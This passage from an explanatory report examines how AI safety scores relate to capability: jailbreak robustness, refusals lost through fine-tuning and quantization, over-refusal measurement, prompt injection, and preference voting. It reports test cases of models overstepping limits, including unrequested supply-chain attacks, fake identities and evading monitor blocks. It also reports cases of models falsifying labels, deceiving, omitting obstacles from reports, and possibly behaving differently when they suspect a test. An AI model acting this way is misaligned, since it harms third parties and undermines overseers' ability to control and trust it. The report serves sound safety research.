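|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tries per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

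The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled an attacker's work. The averages are uncertain because each level had 20 successes. The difference between the top and bottom levels is only about twice its standard error, and the middle three levels are indistinguishable.

Doubling the average number of tries an attacker needs also gives only modest protection against a persistent one. An average of 22.6 tries corresponds to a success rate of 4.4% per try. If tries were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once about 99% of the time.

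The paper reports some clear exceptions. An automated attacker that could reword harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark succeeded within a few tries, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules rather than a lack of robustness, since many of the reworded requests asked for information that OpenAI's policies may allow. That is plausible, but it limits the good results to tasks where the right behaviour is unambiguous, because longer reasoning can't make up for an unclear rule.

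More reasoning sometimes helped the attacker, too. When the attacker tried to make the model give the correct answer multiplied by seven, a little more reasoning made the attack more successful, because the model had to be capable enough to carry out the instruction. The success rate fell only with still more reasoning. Another attack makes a model reason less, and o1-mini was considerably more vulnerable to it than o1-preview.

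OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, both of which are now old. Newer results point to a similar benefit with similar limits. Thinking made Kimi K2 only slightly harder to attack in the prompt-injection competition's replay, and a persistent attacker still succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning in some of Anthropic's scenarios.

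## How can safety change while benchmark scores stay the same?

A model's refusals come mostly from post-training, the training after it has learned to predict text, and from safeguards the developer adds around the model. Its answers to MMLU questions depend mostly on what it learned before post-training. Someone who later adapts the model can therefore accidentally weaken its refusals with little effect on its MMLU score.

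The clearest evidence comes from experiments that alter one model and test it before and after, so that nothing else differs.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job, such as answering a company's customers. It changes the model's parameters θ by an amount Δθ, chosen to minimise

−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where uᵢ is a request in the new training data and aᵢ is the answer the model should learn to give. The total shrinks as those answers become more likely. If the data include no harmful requests, nothing in the formula rewards the model for continuing to refuse them.

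In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on ordinary instruction-and-answer datasets, then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows how many got a 5.

| Model | Training data | Most harmful responses before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
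| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data only partly solved the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8% with 250 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the original rate.

However, GPT-3.5 Turbo's general ability declined in this experiment. Its score on MT-Bench, which grades chat answers out of 10, fell from 8.00 to 6.68 after the Alpaca training. Qi and colleagues suggest this happened because the model's original training was better than the Alpaca training.

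A second experiment shows more clearly that a model can lose nearly all its refusals but little of its general ability. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples instead, the share of its responses rated most harmful rose from 1.8% to 91.8%. Its MT-Bench score fell only to 7.46, still well above the 6.86 of Llama 2's largest chat model. On seven legal tasks, the altered model did better than the original on three and worse on four.

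Newer studies have repeated the experiment with harmless training data on more models. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 1,000 harmless examples, translated into nine languages. They tested 357 models, counting repeats and variations, on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and on TinyMMLU, a much shorter version of MMLU.

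The results varied by model and training language. Training Gemma 3 4B in English hardly changed how often it complied with harmful requests in English, but training it in Portuguese made it comply with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. Qwen3 0.6B mostly complied with fewer harmful requests after training, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, so it may just have become a worse model.

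Hawkins and colleagues describe safety as decoupled from general ability. A change in a model's TinyMMLU score didn't show whether the model had become more or less safe. Among versions of Gemma 3 1B, compliance with harmful requests tended to rise with the benchmark score, while for Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose as the score fell.

Some of the increase in compliance with harmful requests in other languages could still come from improved ability. The original models usually complied less often in those languages than in English, perhaps because they were less proficient in them. A model that gets better at Portuguese may also get better at carrying out harmful requests in Portuguese, and an MMLU score in English wouldn't show this. The researchers also used fairly aggressive training settings, although safety changed under gentler ones too.

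Even training on mathematics can weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K's grade-school math problems made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B substantially less safe, though training on harmful data had a larger effect. None of these follow-up studies used a leading model, so they don't show how much harmless fine-tuning would weaken the safety of one today.

Researchers disagree about why refusals are so fragile. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers it towards refusing, which would explain why refusals are both easy to lose and easy to restore. Other researchers blame a few unusual training examples or overly aggressive settings.

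The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up could noticeably change the safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) warns that fine-tuned models sometimes answer harmful requests incoherently, and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers.

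### Compressing a model

People who run models on their own computers often compress them first to save memory. The usual method, quantization, stores each parameter less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 16. Users often check only that the compressed model still writes well or answers questions correctly.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that check is enough by comparing 45 compressed versions of six small models with the least compressed version of each. In ten of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers rose or fell only slightly. The table shows five of the ten. AWQ and GPTQ are two popular methods of compressing models to 4 bits.

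| Model | Compression | Change in answer quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |

The quality column warrants caution because it uses BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer is to a reference text. Compression is unlikely to have improved Llama 3.2 1B as much as its scores suggest. The refusal figures also depend on how responses are judged. When a language model judged them, the largest change in any version was 57 points rather than 68.

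In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), compressing Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits lowered its score on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, by only 1.7%. That made it the most robust model on the accuracy tests, but its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%, the largest drop of any model in the study.

One likely reason is that compression methods are designed to match the original model's calculations as closely as possible, without giving refusals special protection. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) makes this argument and cites earlier work in which compressed models became unsafe while still predicting text well. Kadadekar looked for more specific damage inside his models and found that the parts most active on harmful requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest. However, this was true of both the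 versions that kept their refusals and those that lost them.

Compression doesn't always weaken refusals. Seven of Kadadekar's ten worrying cases were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. The judged refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in each of the 22 versions that used a different set of methods at roughly 4 bits or more. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can even make a model refuse more. Like the fine-tuning results, these results come from small models, so they are weak evidence about the large models that companies run on their own servers.

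### Ten minutes and seven hours

Safety improvements usually take deliberate work by the developer. The UK AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading systems by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. It compared two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

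The Institute credits improvements like this to extra layers of protection, including safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and faster fixes for known weaknesses. It judges that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into building, testing and deploying them. The weak correlation between ability and robustness in Gray Swan's competition fits this view.

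Comparing the two systems can't establish the cause on its own. The Institute doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check how much their general ability differed. The time it takes to find a jailbreak also depends partly on the expert and on luck.

A comparison within one system is more convincing. The Institute found that the same model could take much longer to break on biological misuse than on other kinds of harmful request. General ability can't explain this difference by itself, because the model is the same in both cases. Developers have defended biology especially heavily, and some of their monitoring covers only one subject. Biological misuse may also be easier to block because such requests have fewer legitimate uses. Even within a single category, systems sometimes answered harmful requests that came with no jailbreak.

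Safeguards also depend on how people access a model. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies people already have. A model that is well protected on its developer's website can therefore be poorly protected on someone's own computer, even though its knowledge is the same.

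### The refusal threshold

A safety score can rise because a model gets better at recognising harmful requests, or because it refuses more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates these two causes.

Suppose a model forms an impression of how harmful each request is, and refuses when that impression exceeds a threshold t. For harmless requests, perceived harmfulness follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and for harmful requests the mean is 2. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The model then refuses

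Φ(2 − t) of harmful requests and Φ(−t) of harmless ones,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The first two rows below describe this model with two different thresholds. The third describes a model that is better at telling the requests apart, with means of 0 and 3.

| Invented model | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
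| Original | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Stricter | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| More discerning | 1 | 98% | 16% |

A test made up only of harmful requests gives the stricter model and the more discerning model the same score, even though they are very different for users. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 blocks 14 more harmful requests but also about 3,400 more harmless ones. MMLU scores would probably not reflect either change.

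To find out which change has happened, researchers need the refusal rate for harmful requests, H, and the rate for harmless ones, F. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, they can then calculate

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z is the inverse of Φ. The first number, d′, measures how well the model separates the two kinds of request. It is 2 for both the original and the stricter model. The second, c, shows where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between the two means, and a lower value means a greater readiness to refuse. It falls from 0 in the original model to −1 in the stricter one.

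Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these formulas to 13 models. They kept the users' requests the same and changed only the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. These instructions might be to answer directly or to refuse anything that could enable harm.

All 13 models refused more readily with the second kind of prompt than with the first, and the average c fell from 0.553 to 0.302. If d′ stays at 2.4, a typical value in the study, this raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. The type of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. So a developer who adds a cautious system prompt will usually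 get a better score on harmful requests without making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The models differed widely in d′, so a higher safety score sometimes reflects better judgement. The experiment changed the models' instructions rather than their training, and safety training may well improve d′ even where a prompt doesn't. The researchers tested the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open models.

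### Tests that catch excessive caution

To find out whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more of both, testers need harmless requests that look harmful. *XSTest* (2023) provides 250 of these, written by hand, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 prompts that a model might wrongly refuse, including a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to detect models that never refuse.

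Models with a lower threshold for refusing should reject more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, which would explain the trade-off that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between HarmBench and the harder subset of OR-Bench.

Current models rarely fail XSTest, the older test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), they refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests. The low XSTest figures may reflect real progress, or developers may have trained their models on similar prompts since 2023. Either way, XSTest can no longer distinguish much between current models.

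Part of the gap comes from how researchers choose the prompts. The original model in the example refuses 16% of harmless requests when their average perceived harmfulness is 0. If the requests look more suspicious, with an average of 1, it refuses 50%, even though its threshold and judgement haven't changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) describes a test built this way, from prompts close to the boundary between answering and refusing. Every model family refused more of these than of ordinary OR-Bench prompts, and refusals rose sharply in Llama 2 models that had seemed to refuse little. An over-refusal rate therefore depends on the choice of prompts, just as an attack success rate depends on the attacker.

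Sometimes a separate classifier blocks a prompt, rather than the model refusing it. On OR-Bench's harder subset, a classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the classifier. Anthropic could raise or lower the classifier's blocking rate without retraining Opus 5 or changing what it knows.

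### Does safety training work better on larger models?

Post-training and ability may not be entirely separate causes, because a more capable model might learn more from the same safety training. An early experiment at Anthropic, which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, seems to support this. They asked 324 paid workers to make models behave badly in conversation and collected 38,961 attempts. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions:

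- a plain language model with one example of a conversation
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a filtered version, which wrote 16 responses and kept the two that a scoring model rated least harmful
- a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that the scoring model rates highly.

Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other three versions showed no clear trend with size. Size may therefore have made RLHF more effective, but it didn't protect models without safety training.

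Even this result is open to doubt, because Ganguli and colleagues measured harm with the same scoring model they had used to train the RLHF models. Larger models may just have been better at getting high scores from it. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size, but those ratings were noisy too. Reviewers who read the same conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had worked, with an agreement score of 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Three model sizes are also too few to rule out chance.

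If the effect is real, general ability and resistance to attack should rise together among models with similar safety training, even if they don't across developers. Larger Claude models did better in the prompt-injection competition, which would fit this prediction, but the reason could also be that a company puts more safety work into its best model.

The filtered models were the hardest to attack overall, and the smallest of them was about as hard to attack as the largest. A simple filter improved safety more than a 19-fold increase in size did. But Ganguli and colleagues noticed that the filtered models often stayed harmless by being evasive, so some of their advantage probably came from being less helpful to everyone.

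## When does greater ability lower a safety score?

Greater ability lowers a safety score when producing the harmful result takes ability. A more capable model may know more dangerous facts, follow a harmful instruction more faithfully, or finish a harmful task that a weaker model would fail. A falling score may therefore mean that newer models behave worse, or only that they are more competent. Some falling scores start to rise once models are capable enough, and a negative correlation in one generation of models may disappear in the next.

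### Scoring knowledge backwards

The simplest case is a test of dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues reverse the scores on one such test, WMDP, so almost anything that makes a model better at biology makes its score worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that anyone could produce a trend like this by switching the answers to simple true-or-false questions.

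Ren and colleagues had a better reason to reverse the WMDP score, since a model that knows less biology is less useful to someone making a weapon. But training a model to withhold what it knows also makes it safer, and this may not improve its WMDP score at all.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling means that results get worse as models get larger or train with more computing power. To find out how often this happens, McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest with a top prize of $100,000. They received 99 entries, gave 11 of them third prizes of $5,000 each, and awarded no higher prizes.

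Participants developed their tasks on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. The organisers then tried the tasks on other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, to rule out results specific to GPT-3. Training the largest models took about 100,000 times as much computing power as training the smallest. Human workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the larger models really were getting easy questions wrong.

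McKenzie and colleagues suggest several causes. Larger models rely more on text they have memorised, so they more often "correct" a typo when told to copy a sentence exactly. They may also imitate bad reasoning common in their training text, pick up a misleading pattern from examples in the prompt, or answer an easier question that resembles the real one.

Most of these tasks have little to do with safety. The contest also can't show how common inverse scaling is, because it offered money for finding examples, and even then most entries didn't win.

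Many of the trends didn't last either. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, results fell at first but rose again in sufficiently large models. One of the prize-winning tasks, NeQA, suggests how this can happen. It takes ordinary questions and inserts the word "not". Suppose each question has two options, and a model knows the original fact with probability k and notices the "not" with probability n. If it doesn't know the fact, it guesses. If it knows the fact but misses the "not", it gets the question wrong. Its accuracy is then

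½(1 − k) + kn = ½ + k(n − ½).

More knowledge lowers the score while n is below a half and raises it once n is above a half. In this invented example, the middle model does worst because it knows enough to be wrong consistently:

| Model | Knows the fact | Notices the "not" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 10% | 46% |
| Medium | 90% | 20% | 23% |
| Large | 95% | 95% | 93% |

A researcher who tested only the small and medium models would report inverse scaling, while one who tested only the medium and large models would report that scores improve with size.

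Adding one worked example to the prompt made every trend U-shaped or flat. This is encouraging, but someone has to know about a problem before writing an example that fixes it.

Performance can also rise with model size and then fall, as it did on a task called Prompt Injection. The prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text that follows, and that text then contains an instruction. Of the winning tasks, this one most resembles a modern safety test, and extrapolating from the smaller models would have overestimated how well the largest ones did.

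Longer reasoning, like greater size, can lower a model's score. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer, so the benefit that Zaremba and colleagues found isn't universal. But here too, the researchers built the tasks to produce the effect.

### How TruthfulQA changed direction

TruthfulQA was one of the earliest and best-known cases of a safety score that fell as models got larger. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. They tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and similar models. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

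A larger model can plausibly be less truthful than a smaller one if both learn only to predict text. For example, many people have written that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. When asked about this, a small model might give an answer too vague to be false, while a larger one fluently repeats the myth. Lin and colleagues concluded that changing the training objective would improve truthfulness more than making models bigger.

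By 2024 the trend had reversed. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores rose strongly with general ability. Chat training probably explains some of the change, as Lin and colleagues expected, but it can't explain all of it, because scores also rose with ability among base models, which have had no chat training.

Perhaps larger models learn to distinguish what people often write from what is true, which would give TruthfulQA a U-shaped curve too. The questions had also been public for three years by then, so some models may have seen the answers in training. The link with ability was much weaker when chat models wrote their own answers and were graded only on truth. Lin and colleagues' result described the models of 2021 fairly well but poorly predicted how later models would score.

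### Following the wrong instruction

Assistants need to follow instructions well to be useful, but a model that does this better may also be better at following harmful instructions. *DecodingTrust* (2023) compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on toxicity, bias, privacy, resistance to attack and other aspects of trustworthiness. GPT-4 generally did better. But when the system prompt contained a jailbreak, or the examples in the prompt were misleading, GPT-4 was much easier to manipulate because it followed instructions more precisely.

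Vulnerability to prompt injection is a fault in how a model behaves, unlike the dangerous knowledge that WMDP measures. Developers can train a model to recognize whose instructions to follow without making the model worse at following instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such training, in which an automated attacker tries to mislead the model while it works on legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's internal tests, the failure rate on indirect prompt injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

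On a set of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's own test had put Sol at 20.0%. The newer model was both more capable and more resistant to malicious instructions. GPT-4 did show the opposite result in 2023, but that result isn't an unavoidable consequence of following instructions well.

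### Trying and succeeding

A weak model can also look safe because it is bad at doing harm. Suppose two models each attempt a harmful task in 20% of runs. The weaker model completes 10% of its attempts, and the stronger one completes 90%. The chance of harm in any run is

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(completion | attempt),

where the last term is the chance that an attempt succeeds. This gives 2% for the weaker model and 18% for the stronger one. A test that counts only completed harm makes the weaker model look nine times as safe, though both are equally willing. Now suppose the developer trains the stronger model until it makes an attempt in only 5% of runs:

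| Model | Runs with an attempt | Attempts completed | Runs with completed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Stronger | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Stronger, after more safety training | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

The retrained model attempts harm a quarter as often as the weaker one but succeeds more than twice as often. Anthropic has made a similar point about a real model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, a summary of its system card, reports that Anthropic considered the model its best-aligned up to then, and also the one likely to pose the greatest risk from misalignment. Its harmful actions were rarer but could do more damage.

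The completion rate is useful for deciding whether to deploy a model today, because it measures how often the model would carry out the harmful task. The attempt rate is a better warning about the next model, which will probably be more competent.

Greater competence can raise the rate of harm on any one task only until a model completes every attempt. At the same rate of attempts, going from 10% to 90% completed multiplies the harm by nine, but going from 90% to 100% adds only a ninth. Above 90%, differences between models mostly reflect how often they try. As models become more capable, they start to complete harder tasks, and the rate of harm on those tasks can rise in the same way.

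Tests of AI agents differ in whether they count all attempted harmful actions or only completed ones. Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition counted only completed actions, so an agent that tried and failed would have looked safe.

One OpenAI test separately measures whether an agent engages with a simulated message board full of improper instructions and whether it follows those instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none.

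Testers can also choose a harmful act that takes no skill, so that nearly every attempt succeeds. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did this when it tested whether models would falsify data labels.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a recent case of a newer model doing worse. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's September 2026 release, using simulations of a difficult cybersecurity exercise. Earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the agent's tools returned, so no real system was at risk.

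Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked for one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which should block this activity in the public product, were switched off.

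Astra completed attacks at 4.6 times Sol's rate, but completion rates don't measure how much more willing it was to attack. A model must attempt an attack to complete one, so Astra must have tried in at least 29.2% of runs and Sol in at least 6.3%. Sol's attempt rate could be much higher than that. If Sol tried in 30% of runs and completed about a fifth of those attempts, while Astra completed almost all of its attempts, the two models would have been about equally willing.

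Skill probably explains some of the gap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a separate test in which models tried to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, although a configuration error made the task easier than AISI intended.

Astra probably also had a greater tendency to attempt attacks. AISI says that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than OpenAI's earlier models. This activity included completed attacks as well as steps such as creating fake identities to deceive software developers.

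The instructions made a large difference. In an earlier count in OpenAI's system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits. When AISI made the limits more explicit, the count fell to 2 of 500. It isn't clear why AISI's later figure of 29.2% is more than twice the earlier one.

Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did, so it was more careful than they were about checking with the user. But it was still not careful enough, because when it got an automated reply to use its best judgement, it sometimes went ahead even after recognising that the reply was automated.

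Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. AISI can't yet rule out that Astra attacked only when it was sure that nothing was real, which would make the results much weaker evidence about what it would do outside a test. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions, so a model that attacks only when it believes it is in a test could still attack real systems.

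### The same two models on other tests

With only two models, any difference in their safety scores gives a perfect correlation with ability, either positive or negative. More runs would measure the gap between Sol and Astra more precisely, but they wouldn't show what caused it or what the next model will do. Adding GPT-5.5 helps only a little, because three models are still too few to rule out chance.

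Other tests of the same two models gave the opposite result. Lower is better in every row of this table, and the first three rows show results at each model's maximum reasoning effort.

| What the test counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Retrying or evading an action that a monitor had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a barrier such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
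| Causing unintended outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifying data labels (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first row is the closest to AISI's test. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target, called a honeypot, in nearby infrastructure that they had no permission to attack. The test counts any substantial attack on the honeypot, whether or not it works, so Sol can't score better because its attacks fail. That could explain part of the contrast with AISI's result, but the scenarios differ in other ways. OpenAI designed the honeypot after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In training, it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, but it says it didn't build training environments to match this test.

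OpenAI ran most of these tests on its own models. Astra may have behaved well partly because it recognised them as tests. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo therefore doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that Astra is well aligned.

The best answer to this objection comes from 54,218 real coding tasks that OpenAI employees had previously given to its models. OpenAI replayed them with both models and simulated the results of their actions. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. (A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

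Within the GPT-5.6 family, the rate of unintended outcomes in the office tasks didn't consistently rise or fall with ability. It was 19.7% for Luna, 13.5% for the more capable Terra, and 18.8% for Sol, the most capable of the three.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope.

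The same model had become better at complex tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less likely to stop before finishing a job, but it could also continue without asking permission and use outside tools when this was unsafe. Both changes may come from the same tendency. A model that gives up less easily gets past more obstacles, and some of those obstacles are limits set by the user or built into the system to stop it.

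If so, this cause of a lower score is more worrying than greater knowledge or competence, because it changes what the model tries to do. Jain describes a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through difficulties. OpenAI hasn't published the test results, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. GPT-6 Astra's results on OpenAI's own tests suggest that a more capable model can stay within its limits better than its predecessor.

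Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks in testing, so OpenAI adjusted how readily it refuses high-risk requests. OpenAI's models became more capable from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, while their results on its alignment tests improved, then declined in the version it shelved, then returned to roughly the earlier level on most measures.

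A public comparison of safety and ability would normally include GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't released and so can't be tested by outsiders. If developers hold back the models whose safety declined most, correlations across released models will understate how often a gain in ability comes with worse behaviour.

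## Why can people prefer a model that is less safe?

People who vote between two answers reward qualities they can see, such as completeness and agreeableness. They usually can't see harm that comes later or affects someone else, and they tend to mark down refusals. Averaging the votes then hides rare failures, even serious ones. Raters can often recognise an unsafe answer when asked to look for one, but most preference ratings don't include that instruction.

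### From votes to a ranking

To turn votes into Bradley–Terry ratings like Chatbot Arena's, a program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. With two models, A and B, and no ties, it chooses the difference d = ξ_A − ξ_B that maximises

W_A ln σ(d) + W_B ln σ(−d),

where W_A and W_B are the numbers of wins and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the chance that A beats B. The solution is

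d = ln(W_A / W_B).

If A wins 5,500 of 10,000 votes, d is ln(5,500/4,500), or about 0.2. With more models, the program fits all the strengths at once, so it can rank two models that nobody has compared directly.

Suppose that A gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 10,000, and that the voter notices and chooses B. Over 10,000 votes, A loses one win, and d falls by 0.0004. The standard error of d is then about 0.02, or 50 times as large, and would shrink to the size of the effect only after about 25 million votes. Yet a service that used A for a million conversations daily would give dangerous advice 100 times a day.

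The formula also treats every loss alike, so a loss caused by dangerous advice lowers A's rating no more than one caused by a clumsy opening sentence. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking that gives priority to matches between pairs of models with few votes or uncertain win rates. This makes the ratings more precise but doesn't give severe failures any more weight.

### How voters treat refusals

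Refusals are far more common than disasters, so they affect ratings more. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 Arena votes on single prompts. It used a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses to separate ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morality, from technical ones, where the model lacks the information or ability to answer. The classifier labelled 88% of test responses correctly. In a companion paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), two language models judged the same pairs of responses.

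| Response | Share of responses | Wins with users | Wins with GPT-4o | Wins with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.1% | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 31% | 27% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%.

GPT-4o picked ethical refusals as the winner almost four times as often as users did, but part of that gap comes from ties. Users declared a tie in 41% of matches involving an ethical refusal, compared with 19% for GPT-4o, and both chose the other response about half the time. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score 28.5% with users, 34.5% with Llama and 40.5% with GPT-4o, while ordinary answers score about 51% with all three. Ethical refusals still score higher with the language models than with users, but the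 gap is smaller than it is in the win rates. Users and GPT-4o almost agree on technical refusals.

On the same half-a-win basis, an ethical refusal loses a model about 0.23 of a win with users. A model that refuses this way in 2.7% of conversations therefore loses about 60 times as much as Model A lost through its dangerous advice. A developer would gain more votes by reducing refusals than by fixing the rare dangerous advice.

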